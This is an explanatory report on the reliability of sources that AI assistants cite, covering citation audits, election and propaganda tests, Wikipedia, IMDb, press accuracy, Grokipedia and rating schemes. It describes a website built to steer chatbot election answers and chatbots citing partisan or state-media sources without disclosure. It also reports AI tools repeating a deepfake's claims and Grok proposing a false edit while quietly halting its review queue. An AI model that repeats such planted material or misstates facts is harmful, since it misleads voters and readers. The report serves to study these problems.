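Most of the sites that assistants cite are obscure. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, the 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of citations, and the rest went to thousands of others, 59.1% of which appeared only once. They measured this inequality with the Gini index, which economists use for incomes:

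G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of citations that site *i* received, *n* is the number of sites and x̄ is the average number of citations per site. The sum runs over every pair of sites, in both orders. The index is 0 if all sites receive the same number of citations, and close to 1 if one site receives nearly all of them. For four sites with 1, 1, 1 and 7 citations, it is 0.45. For the four assistants together, it was 0.68. Individually, ChatGPT's citations were the most concentrated, at 0.65, and Copilot's the least, at 0.49.

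An assistant that draws on a wide spread of sources will cite many sites that few people have ever checked. Allaham and Diakopoulos managed to extract the text of 19,154 cited pages, 72.9% of the total, and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Pangram rated about 16% of the pages as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share was about 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

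Nearly all of these pages (97.1%) came from outside the 25 most-cited sites. Some sites seem to consist almost entirely of such pages. Pangram flagged all 62 cited pages from iere.org and all 41 from biologyinsights.com. It also flagged 35 of 78 pages from The Times of India, but only 15 of 1,180 from Wikipedia. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 flagged pages by hand and found no notice that AI had helped write them.

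The 16% figure depends on the accuracy of the detector, Pangram. It made no mistakes on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 AI texts that the researchers generated for the test. With only 200 human texts, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, but that would explain only about 240 of the 3,056 flagged pages.

Missed AI text is a bigger problem. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tried Pangram on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, it classified 33 (31.4%) as human-written. If Pangram misses the same proportion elsewhere and raises no false alarms, the true share of AI-generated pages is about 23%. But nobody had confirmed that AI wrote all 105 articles, so the miss rate is uncertain. Allaham and Diakopoulos treat 16% as a lower bound. They could not test the remaining 27% of sources, many of which were PDFs, videos or pages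 that had disappeared.

A detector also doesn't measure whether a page is accurate. Pangram flagged 44 pages on PubMed Central, and some of those may be sound papers whose authors used AI to improve their English. Pages that nobody checked before publication are a greater worry.

### Same question, different links

An assistant can give different links each time it is asked the same question, which makes all these counts harder to interpret. Sielinski asked Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT 200 questions on each of three subjects (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear), once a day for nine days. He compared pairs of answers to the same question using the Jaccard index, which is the number of sites that both answers cite divided by the number that either cites. If one answer cites IMDb, Wikipedia and The Guardian, and the next cites IMDb, Wikipedia and Reddit, the index is 2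 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

| Assistant | Typical overlap between two runs | Pairs of runs with exactly the same sites |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.29–0.31 | 0.1% or less |
| SearchGPT | 0.33–0.40 | 5–8% |
| Perplexity | 0.50 | 3–5% |

Changes to the web don't explain this, because the citations also shifted when Sielinski repeated the running gear questions every ten minutes for about four hours, too short a time for many pages to change.

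Averaging over many questions removes only some of this variation. In one set of 200 answers about running gear, SearchGPT gave Tom's Guide 9.5% of its citations and Runner's World 6.0%. To estimate how much these shares could vary by chance, Sielinski repeatedly drew random sets of answers from the 200, allowing repeats, and recalculated the shares each time. The middle 95% of results ran from about 5.5% to 12.5% for Tom's Guide and from 4.0% to 8.0% for Runner's World. Because the ranges overlap, one day's data isn't enough to tell which site SearchGPT cites more.

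A single day's citations can also be badly unrepresentative. National Geographic received 3.2% of Gemini's citations about bird feeders on the first day and almost none on the other eight. Sielinski estimates that narrowing the range to five percentage points takes 40–50 questions for Gemini, about 100 for Perplexity and at least 150 for SearchGPT. These numbers come from shopping questions and may differ for news or biography.

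Profound counted 680 million citations, so chance variation hardly affects its results. But a large sample doesn't correct for a poor choice of questions, and averaging over a long period can hide changes. Profound's first count averaged almost a year of ChatGPT's behaviour and ended three months before the assistant's links to Wikipedia and Reddit fell sharply.

The sites an assistant cites can also differ between its app and its website. Zhen and colleagues pooled the three runs of each question and compared the sites that each Chinese assistant cited in the two versions. The average overlap was 0.51 for DeepSeek and Doubao, 0.30 for Tencent Yuanbao and 0.19 for Qwen. For 64.2% of questions, Qwen's app and website cited no page in common. People who audit only an assistant's website may therefore learn little about what users see on their phones.

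### Two tests of political answers

Counting links is not enough to tell whether a bad source misled the assistant. Two tests from 2026 seem to have had opposite results, although NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took part in both.

For *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), published in Politico Magazine, NewsGuard's analysts gave seven chatbots prompts about the US elections of November 2026. The prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that pose as independent local news. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer told the reader that a site was partisan. In 7.7% of answers, such a site was the only source named in the text.

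ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2%. If each chatbot gave 24 answers, which fits these percentages, that would mean 17 answers for ChatGPT and seven for Grok. The differences between the chatbots in the middle are too small to mean much. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that labels news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it stands to gain from a finding that chatbots don't label them.

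The second test had more favourable results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One story blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic monastery, and the leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots tested corrected the premise.

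On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened with an accurate reply or challenge, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. NPR then used a looser standard to compare the chatbots with the ordinary results of Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. A chatbot failed if it never challenged the falsehood, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated it uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often.

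These results are compatible because the tests measured different things. NewsGuard's election test recorded which sites the chatbots cited and whether the chatbots disclosed the sites' politics, while the propaganda test judged whether the main claim in the answer was right. The election test did not show that the answers were false, since a partisan site can publish accurate facts about the candidate it supports.

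An assistant can cite a bad source without repeating its claims. In NPR's test, AI answers linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely the same rate as search engines did, yet the chatbots usually rejected the false story. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of answers about foreign policy in Forum AI's test of four chatbots cited state-controlled outlets. That figure alone doesn't show how many of those answers repeated propaganda. Bad sources may still do harm, since Claude's failed answers in NPR's test contained state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did.

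The supply of better sources probably matters most. NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every false story in the propaganda test, and stories about a war attract reporters from many countries. A congressional race may get little independent coverage. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

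One person can fill such a gap. Ben Torres Ezrick used AI to build the Ballot Brief, a website designed to influence what chatbots tell voters. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that in tests by The Washington Post, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used voter guides from established nonprofits, but it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round. Some assistants are more vulnerable than others. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) found that ChatGPT picked up a group of fake local news sites that Google's products avoided.

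A new falsehood creates the same kind of gap, because nobody has had time to debunk it. On October 20, 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Quillane's birth year is more like a local election than a famous piece of propaganda, because only a few pages mention it and none corrects the others.

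The election test also didn't compare assistants with search engines, so we can't tell from it whether voters would have done better with an ordinary Google search. NPR asked all its questions in English. When NewsGuard asked about the Taiwanese petition in Mandarin, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik to support the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed it. ChatGPT had treated the same numbers with suspicion in English, but because these were two different assistants, we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the language.

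## What can Wikipedia, IMDb and press articles be trusted for?

Wikipedia, IMDb and newspapers have different ways of catching an error such as a wrong birth year for Dora Quillane. On Wikipedia, the error can appear as soon as somebody saves the edit, and other volunteers may remove it later. IMDb processes a submission before showing it. A newspaper pays a reporter to write the profile and usually an editor to read it. Each process catches some errors and misses others, so a source that is good enough for one kind of claim may be a poor choice for another.

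### Wikipedia

Anyone can edit most articles on the English Wikipedia without registering, and the change usually appears at once. Other volunteers can then correct or undo it. The article's public history keeps every version, so a reader can see when someone added a claim and whether anybody objected. On the German Wikipedia, by default, readers don't see a newcomer's edit until an experienced editor has checked it for obvious vandalism.

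An IBM study in 2003 found that volunteers usually repaired crude vandalism on Wikipedia before most readers could see it. Plausible falsehoods are harder to notice. In 2005 an anonymous editor falsely wrote that the American journalist John Seigenthaler had once been a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, and the claim stayed in Seigenthaler's biography for about four months.

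Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires editors to immediately remove contentious claims about living people that have no source or a poor one. It also requires a footnote for every quotation and for anything an editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. Other statements must be checkable somewhere but don't need a footnote, so an uncited sentence may comply with the policy even though a reader can't tell whether it came from a book or from somebody's memory.

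In the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy, the journal Nature asked experts in 2005 to review Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica articles on 42 science topics, and tried to hide which encyclopedia each article came from. The experts counted 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per article. They found four serious errors, such as misunderstandings of important concepts, in each encyclopedia.

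Britannica called Nature's study "fatally flawed". Nature had used excerpts of some articles and stitched others together, so a reviewer could have marked something as missing when it was in the full article. Britannica also pointed out that, by Nature's count, Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies. Nature replied that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias and that its reviewers' mistakes didn't favour either. Whoever was right, the study tested only 42 science articles more than twenty years ago, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of a minor actor's biography today.

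Other early comparisons found Wikipedia reliable on basic facts. In 2006 the historian Roy Rosenzweig compared 25 of its biographies of Americans with those in two other reference works. He found Wikipedia "surprisingly accurate" about names, dates and events, but poor at separating important details from trivial ones. In 2007 the German computer magazine c't looked up 150 terms in four digital encyclopedias, examined 56 of them closely, and found no more errors in Wikipedia than in its commercial rivals.

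An article can be free of errors and still leave out what the reader needs. In 2008 Kevin Clauson and colleagues looked for answers to 80 questions about drugs in Wikipedia and in Medscape Drug Reference, a database for health professionals. They found no factual errors in Wikipedia's answers, but Wikipedia had answers to only 40% of the questions and to none of those about dosage. Medscape had answers to 82.5%. If an accurate article omits a dangerous drug interaction, a patient who reads it may conclude that the combination is safe.

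Quality also depends on how many people look at an article. Roughly 40,000 active editors look after about seven million articles in English, and they give some far more attention than others. Amy Bruckman, a professor who studies online communities, has said that Wikipedia is extraordinarily accurate on the whole but that its short articles can be "total garbage".

Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own editors, with their own gaps in knowledge. Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* mentions a Chinese woman who wrote long, fabricated articles for the Chinese edition, mostly about medieval Russian history. Few Chinese editors could check the Russian sources she listed. Yifan, a fantasy novelist, found the hoaxes while doing research and exposed them in June 2022, after they had gone undetected for about a decade. Wikipedia's editors then investigated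 and deleted the articles.

*Wikipedia is not a reliable source*, Wikipedia's page on its own reliability, warns that errors can go unnoticed for years, that some may never be fixed, and that someone may undo a valid correction. Because of this, editors can't cite one Wikipedia article as a source for another, or cite websites that copy Wikipedia or printed books derived mainly from it. Without this rule, editors could use a mistake in one article to support the same mistake in another.

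The footnotes are often the most useful part of a Wikipedia article. The one for Quillane's birth year leads to the newspaper profile, where a reader could see when it was published, whether the reporter explained where the year came from, and whether the profile supports the Wikipedia sentence. An assistant that links only to the Wikipedia article leaves the reader to find and check the source.

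Some Wikipedia articles cite sources unrelated to their subject. In *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited*, an opinion piece in Wikipedia's newsletter The Signpost, Polygnotus (2026) found the chloroplast paper among the references of a list of Chicago's tallest buildings, and a 1975 paper about the sedative lorazepam and sexual disorders among those of an article about a fish.

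Polygnotus blames text that people pasted in from ChatGPT. Many Wikipedia references contain a PMID, a number that identifies a paper in the medical database PubMed, and language models have learned to imitate the format. Millions of these numbers are assigned to real papers, so an invented PMID usually opens a genuine page, and a program that looks only for broken links would miss it.

### IMDb

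IMDb grew out of lists of actors and films that fans compiled in an online discussion group in 1990. Amazon has owned it since 1998. By September 2025 it had records of 25.9 million titles and 14.8 million people. The public still supplies much of this information, but IMDb's software and paid staff process it before it appears, whereas Wikipedia's editors can publish their contributions themselves. In 2012 a spokesperson said that submissions went through "a series of consistency checks", and that occasional mistakes were inevitable given the volume.

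A consistency check might catch a death date that comes before a birth date, but not a publicist's claim that a client is three years younger than they are. IMDb's filmography pages don't name the contributor behind each credit, and its birth dates have no footnotes. If a contributor sends IMDb a newspaper article as proof of Quillane's birth year, later readers see only the year. Wikipedia screens less than IMDb before publication, but it shows readers much more of its evidence.

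IMDb is most reliable for the credits of released films, because viewers can check them against the film. If it lists Quillane as the second lead in a thriller, anyone who has the film can watch the closing titles, and a popular film has many viewers who might report a mistake. Roles that IMDb marks as uncredited need more care, because they depend on someone recognizing a face or knowing about the production.

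Even a database that copies a film's on-screen credits exactly may not show who did the work. *Roman Holiday* (1953) credited Ian McLellan Hunter with a story that Dalton Trumbo had written, because the Hollywood studios had blacklisted Trumbo.

Wikipedia's editors generally treat IMDb as unreliable because the public submits so much of its content. Their guidance allows some use of IMDb for hard data about released films, such as cast lists and running times, though editors disagree about how much. It more readily allows writing credits that IMDb receives directly from the Writers Guild of America. Editors reject IMDb's trivia and biographies, which fans, agents or the subjects themselves may have written and which can't be checked against a film. They also reject its pages on unreleased projects, because the cast may change or the film may never be made.

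Birth dates have caused IMDb particular trouble because performers can lose work if casting directors think they are too old. In 2011 an actress sued the company for publishing her real age, which was 40. The case revealed that she had earlier given IMDb a false birth date that made her seem younger. She lost, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2015.

By early 2017, more than 2,300 people, including ten Academy Award winners, had asked IMDb to remove their dates of birth. A California law would have required it to honour such requests from subscribers, but federal courts struck the law down as a violation of free speech. These disputes were mostly about dates performers wanted to hide, which suggests many of the dates were right. They also show why a date supplied by a performer or agent needs outside confirmation.

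Whole careers can be false too. The London film-makers Gavin Boyter and Guy Ducker invented a director named Yuri Gadyukin and added him to both Wikipedia and IMDb. Wikipedia's editors discovered the hoax in March 2013, after three years and seven months, as Price (2013) reports in *Another Wikipedia Hoax Comes to an End After Nearly Four Years*. Until then, the Wikipedia article and the IMDb page could have appeared to confirm each other, although both came from the same hoax.

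Nobody appears to have compared a large random sample of IMDb credits with those in the films themselves, so the error rate for credits is unknown. This would be simple to do for recent releases, but checking birth dates would be much harder because birth records are private in many places.

### The press

Newspapers and magazines can report facts that nobody has published before. A reporter interviews people, attends a trial or reads documents, and an editor asks questions before publication. Some magazines also employ fact-checkers to confirm each statement separately, but most daily newspapers don't have the time. Notes and recordings rarely appear with the article, so readers usually have to trust the publication's account of an interview.

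A newspaper's website carries much more than its own reporting. The Associated Press, Reuters and AFP are news agencies that sell stories to other outlets, so ten newspapers cited in one answer may all have published the same report.

Other outlets rewrite a rival's story without doing any new reporting. Price's post about Gadyukin does this openly. It quotes and links to a Daily Dot article, and adds some comments on what librarians can learn from the hoax. An assistant that cited the post for how the hoax began would be relying on the Daily Dot at second hand. Many rewrites are less open about where their facts came from.

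Opinion columns and advertisements can appear under the same web address as news reports. A column is a good source for what the columnist thinks, but editors may let it use facts more selectively than a news report. An advertiser may have paid for an article about a diet supplement and approved its wording. The "sponsored" label is easy to see on the page, but a program that extracts only the main text might miss it.

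Some errors in the press now come from AI-written text. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer reading list that recommended 15 books, only five of which existed. A freelancer had used AI to write it for a company that sells supplements to newspapers, and the Sun-Times newsroom hadn't checked it. The technology site CNET had to correct 41 of 77 articles it published with the help of an AI tool in 2022 and 2023. One gave the interest earned in a year on $10,000 at 3% as $10,300, which is the total balance.

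Researchers have often measured the accuracy of newspapers by asking the people in the stories about errors. In an American survey that Scott Maier of the University of Oregon published in 2005, about 4,800 people whom 14 newspapers had used as sources reported errors in 61% of local news and feature stories.

That figure overstates the number of factual mistakes, because it includes complaints about emphasis and missing context, and people may object to an accurate story they dislike. It could also miss errors about things the interviewee didn't know about. It can't show whether newspapers are more accurate than Wikipedia, because Nature's experts counted faults in science articles, while Maier's respondents judged stories that quoted them.

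In a later study, Maier found that newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of the articles with factual errors, so the lack of a correction is weak evidence that an article is right. Even when a newspaper corrects an article, rewrites on other sites may stay uncorrected, and an assistant working from a stored copy may still have the old text.

An accurate article can also mislead. Suppose a newspaper reports that prosecutors have charged an actor with fraud, and a jury acquits the actor a year later. The article is still right about the charge. But an assistant that cites it when asked whether the actor committed fraud would mislead the user, even if its answer matched the article word for word.

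### When the sources copy each other

In February 2009, just before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous editor added "Wilhelm" to the ten first names in Guttenberg's German Wikipedia article. The newspaper Bild printed the extended name on its front page. Other outlets repeated it, including the website of the news magazine Der Spiegel. When a Wikipedia editor asked for evidence of the extra name, another cited Der Spiegel's article.

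Wikipedia now had a respectable but circular reference for the name, and a reader who checked several newspapers would have found the same name there. The hoaxer then described the trick anonymously on BILDblog, a website that criticises the German press. If the hoaxer had kept quiet, the best correction would have come from Guttenberg or an official record.

A Wikipedia article about an invented person lasted much longer. For more than a decade, it credited a Scot named Alan MacMasters with inventing the toaster in the 19th century. According to Input, the article gave his dates as 1865 to 1927, said he had studied at the University of Edinburgh, and included a photograph and a handful of citations. A student had made the story up as a joke, using a friend's name. Newspapers and books then repeated it, so a careful editor checking the story could find printed sources that supported it.

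Dates can expose this kind of copying. If Wikipedia's history shows that "1979" entered Quillane's article in March and the newspaper profile came out in June, the newspaper may have taken the year from Wikipedia, even if Wikipedia now cites the profile for it. If the profile came first, Wikipedia can't have been its source, although both could still be repeating the publicist. IMDb doesn't show readers a comparable history, so it is harder to tell whether IMDb copied a fact or supplied it.

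A missing footnote can also be a warning. In 2009 an Irish student, Shane Fitzgerald, added an invented quotation to the Wikipedia article on the film composer Maurice Jarre, who had just died. Wikipedia's editors removed the quotation because it had no source, but it still reached obituaries in several newspapers, including The Guardian, and stayed there until Fitzgerald told them weeks later. Wikipedia's rule that quotations need a reference worked better here than the newspapers' own checks.

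### Grokipedia

Assistants can also cite Grokipedia, an encyclopedia with different checks from Wikipedia's. It had about 885,000 articles at its launch in October 2025 and more than six million by August 2026. Grok, xAI's language model, writes the articles and accepts or rejects changes to them. Readers can suggest corrections through a form but can't edit articles directly.

Much of Grokipedia's content comes from Wikipedia, whose licence allows copying. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared the two encyclopedias at Grokipedia's launch and found that Grokipedia's articles were much longer but highly derivative, with very different citation practices. Some of Grokipedia's references linked to conversations with Grok. When an answer cites both encyclopedias for the same fact, the second citation may therefore add no independent support.

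In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Bill Adair (2026) counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word biography of him, or about one every 175 words, although the page was labelled as fact-checked by Grok. Only seven of the errors seemed to be entirely invented. A second Grokipedia article merged Adair with a baseball manager of the same name who died in 2002. Wikipedia's biography of Adair had about 700 words and no errors, but Adair thought it gave too much space to trivial events and lacked criticism of his work.

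One person's biography is a tiny sample, but larger comparisons point the same way. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that Adair founded, reported that material Grokipedia had added to Wikipedia's text was often unsupported or misleading. *LLMpedia* (2026) compared Grokipedia with another encyclopedia written by a language model. Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's, but the share of its claims that proved false was more than twice as high. The researchers had built the other encyclopedia, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their result still shows that text closer in wording to a sound article can be less accurate.

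On controversial subjects, Grokipedia's articles are also more likely than Wikipedia's to cite sources that Wikipedia's editors distrust. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta reports Mantzarlis's finding that 85.3% of these Grokipedia articles cited at least one source the editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53% of the Wikipedia articles. Nearly 22% of the Grokipedia articles cited a blacklisted source, compared with 2.0% of the Wikipedia articles.

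Length could explain some of this, because an article with more references has more chances to include a bad one. If each reference carried the same independent risk on both sites, Grokipedia would need about two and a half times as many references per article to go from 53% to 85.3%, which is quite possible for such long articles. It would need about 12 times as many to go from 2.0% to 22%, so the gap in blacklisted sources probably reflects a difference in what the two encyclopedias accept.

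The choice of encyclopedia can also change the slant of an answer. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared 1,614 politicians' biographies on Wikipedia and Grokipedia in February and November 2026. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of the Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the biography's author seemed, and this trend was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies read as further left on Grokipedia. The comparison can't show which encyclopedia describes any of these people more fairly.

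Grok's control over its own corrections is another risk. Columbia Journalism Review reported that on January 31, 2026, Grok proposed adding to Elon Musk's biography that he had never been mentioned in the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. This was false, because Musk's name appeared several times in documents released the day before. A mention in the files isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

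DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision from the previous three months. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on April 24 and none since. To rule out that Grok was just avoiding sensitive subjects, they submitted a simple update saying that SpaceX had begun selling shares to the public in June, but that suggestion received no decision either.

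While the queue was stalled, the articles didn't seem to be changing either. None of the roughly 480 pages with archived copies from before and after April 24 had any change to its main text. Before the halt, the system had accepted 76.5% of factual suggestions, and in its first months it typically took about three minutes to decide. Readers who knew that record had some reason to expect that an obvious omission would soon be fixed.

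The public log was also unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, it showed many approved suggestions as rejected, apparently because the passages they referred to had moved. In the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits were listed as rejected, although the text seemed to include them. A reader who used the log like Wikipedia's edit history could have wrongly concluded that these edits had been turned down.

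According to Adair, Grokipedia resumed updating in late September after a freeze of about five months. The freeze did not make an article's account of the French Revolution outdated, but an assistant that relied on the SpaceX article in July could have described the company as still privately owned and linked to a page that supported the claim.

No published count appears to show how often AI assistants cited Grokipedia's pages after the freeze. The site stayed online, so assistants could still cite the frozen pages, and it received an estimated 6.7 million visits in June. In March, before the freeze, the marketing software company Ahrefs estimated that Grokipedia had 356,000 citations in AI answers, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia.

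### Which source for which claim?

The table rates suitability only. It assumes that the cited page really contains the claim, which the reader still has to check.

| Claim | Wikipedia | IMDb | Press article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film credit | Usually good for leading roles, but the film is better evidence | Good for on-screen credits of released films, which anyone can compare with the titles; poor for unreleased projects | Good for leading roles; casting reports may be out of date by the time the film appears |
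| Birth date | As good as its footnote, which may lead to an interview or a press release | Weak alone: performers have a motive to change it, and readers can't see the evidence | Weak if the year came from the actor or a publicist; much better if the reporter saw a record |
| Quotation | Useful for finding the original through the required footnote | Poor for remarks by real people; lines from a film can be checked against the film | Good if the reporter heard or recorded the words; poor if the article copied them |
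| Medical advice | Background only, because an accurate article may omit doses or interactions | Unsuitable: nobody with medical training has to check it | Can report a new trial or warning, but shouldn't decide a patient's treatment |
| Legal accusation | Useful for finding court records and news reports, but a false claim can survive for months | Unsuitable: its checks aren't designed for legal claims | Good for who made the accusation and when; guilt requires a verdict, and the reader needs the latest report |

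## How are sources rated for reliability, and do the ratings hold up?

Nobody can check every page an assistant cites against the claim it supports, so researchers, advertisers and editors often use reliability ratings instead. Volunteers, a company or a program assign these grades to a publisher, a website or a single page. A rating is quick to look up, but a site's rating averages its good and bad articles together.

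### Wikipedia's perennial sources list

Wikipedia's editors have argued about some publications again and again. Since 2018 the English edition has summarised the results in Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, which has five categories:

| Category | What it means for editors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They can normally cite it | The New York Times, Variety |
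| Marginally reliable | They disagree about it, or it depends on the circumstances | National Review, China Daily |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it, above all for claims about living people | IMDb, Daily Kos, The Daily Wire |
| Deprecated | They may cite it only in rare cases, such as for uncontroversial facts about itself | Daily Mail, RT, Grokipedia |
| Blacklisted | Software blocks links to it, usually because of spam | Natural News, ZoomInfo |

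Any editor can take part in the discussions behind these ratings. They usually start on a public noticeboard, and harder cases go to a formal request for comment, after which an experienced editor sums up the consensus. The archives are public, so a reader who doubts a rating can look up the arguments for it.

The Daily Mail became the first source deprecated by Wikipedia in 2017. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, editors should avoid even the quotations and images in such a source, because the publisher may have manipulated or invented them. Once editors deprecate or blacklist a source, the median citation to it lasts less than a third as long as before.

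Some publications have more than one rating. In 2010 Wikipedia editors judged Fox News biased but generally reliable. In July 2020 they decided that its coverage of politics and science should be used with caution, partly because Fox had played down the COVID-19 pandemic. They became stricter in 2022, and by June 2024 they considered Fox generally unreliable on those two subjects. The downgrade does not apply to its other coverage or its local stations. Editors rate the New York Post marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else, so a program would need to identify an article's topic before looking up the rating.

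Other ratings depend on the date. In mid-2025, the perennial sources list divided CNET's history into three periods. The technology site was generally reliable until October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures bought it. Editors couldn't agree about the next two years, when executives pressed writers to favour advertisers. They rated it generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing the error-filled AI articles described earlier. According to the entry, these reasons may no longer apply, because CNET changed owners again in August 2024. The list also rates The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative site, as generally unreliable under one of its editors and generally reliable under the next.

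On the talk page for Wikipedia's perennial sources list, one editor complained that the list was too long and that some ratings were based on only one or two discussions, had drawn few participants, or had not been discussed for more than five or ten years. In mid-2025, the latest discussion behind the rating of Variety, a film trade magazine, was from 2016.

A site's rating also doesn't show where the site got a particular fact. Editors had rated the German tabloid Bild generally unreliable by 2025, but that rating would not have kept the false "Wilhelm" out of Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg's name, because the Wikipedia editor who defended it cited Der Spiegel.

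### NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check

NewsGuard pays journalists to check news sites against nine criteria. A site gets all the points for a criterion or none of them:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't repeatedly publish false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
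| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses who owns and finances it | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Discloses who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact details or biographies | 5 |

Suppose the newspaper that profiled Dora Quillane rarely publishes corrections and runs advertisements that look like articles, but passes NewsGuard's other seven criteria. It loses 12.5 points for the corrections and 7.5 for the advertisements, so it scores 80, in the "generally credible" band of 75 to 99. The wrong birth year doesn't lower its score, because a single mistake doesn't count as repeatedly publishing falsehoods.

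Now suppose another site often publishes falsehoods but passes every other criterion. It would score 78, in the same band. In practice, such a site would probably also fail on responsible reporting and corrections, which would lower its score to 47.5. NewsGuard treats sites that score at least 60 as broadly credible and tells readers to treat the rest with caution. But a reader who sees only the total can't tell which criteria a site failed, and some matter much more than others for a factual claim. NewsGuard publishes a written explanation with each score for this reason.

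Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is a website that grades the political leaning and factual accuracy of news outlets. As Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Decoding AI Judgment*, its overall credibility rating of high, medium or low is based on a site's accuracy, bias, traffic and age. An accurate site can therefore get a lower rating for being partisan, new or little read. Researchers like MBFC because it covers many outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which tests how AI models that read images respond to news brands, uses MBFC's ratings but describes them as contested and centred on English-language media. It treats them as one professional standard rather than the truth about any outlet.

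### Rating a single page

Google pays people to grade search results according to a public handbook, the Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines. These raters give each result two grades. Page Quality, from Lowest to Highest, depends largely on how far people can trust the page, and Google tells raters to look up what independent sources have written about the site and its author. Needs Met, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets, measures how well the page serves the search. A fan page that gives Quillane's birth year in its first line could do well on Needs Met and badly on Page Quality.

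The handbook sets a higher standard for subjects that can affect a person's health, money or safety, which Google calls "Your Money or Your Life". Seo and colleagues drew on this idea for their grid of subjects and publication types. Google uses the grades to judge whether a change to its ranking system has improved the results overall, not to move individual pages up or down.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, had a language model do similar work. They put 100 questions to 12 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ordinary Google search, and collected 3,996 pages that the systems cited or returned. The grading model read the full text of each page and scored it from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand to check how well the model worked.

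| Measure | What earns a 5 | Judge's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Answers the question with no need to look further | 0.56 |
| Factual accuracy | Supports its claims with primary sources | 0.37 |
| Neutrality | Neutral tone and several viewpoints | 0.50 |
| Freshness | Updated within about a year | 0.91 |
| Ownership | Names its leaders and funding, with contact details | 0.54 |
| Author | Named expert whose credentials a reader can check | 0.44 |
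| Domain authority | Government, university, major news outlet or long-established brand | 0.41 |
| Layout | Easy to read, with no intrusive advertisements | 0.46 |

Jin and colleagues write that the judge stayed within 0.5 points of the students on every measure, but the gaps they report for relevance, freshness and ownership are larger. The judge's instructions also included examples from the set of 45 pages, so its errors on unfamiliar pages may be larger.

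Their overall score counts the first three measures one and a half times:

score = 100 × [1.5 × (relevance + accuracy + neutrality) + the other five] ÷ 47.5

GPT-5's sources scored highest, at 89.1, followed by Grok-4.1-Fast's at 83.4. The other ten systems all scored between 78.3 and 81.8, so their order means little. Gensee, a search tool, came third. Yiying Zhang, the senior author, is affiliated with the company that makes it.

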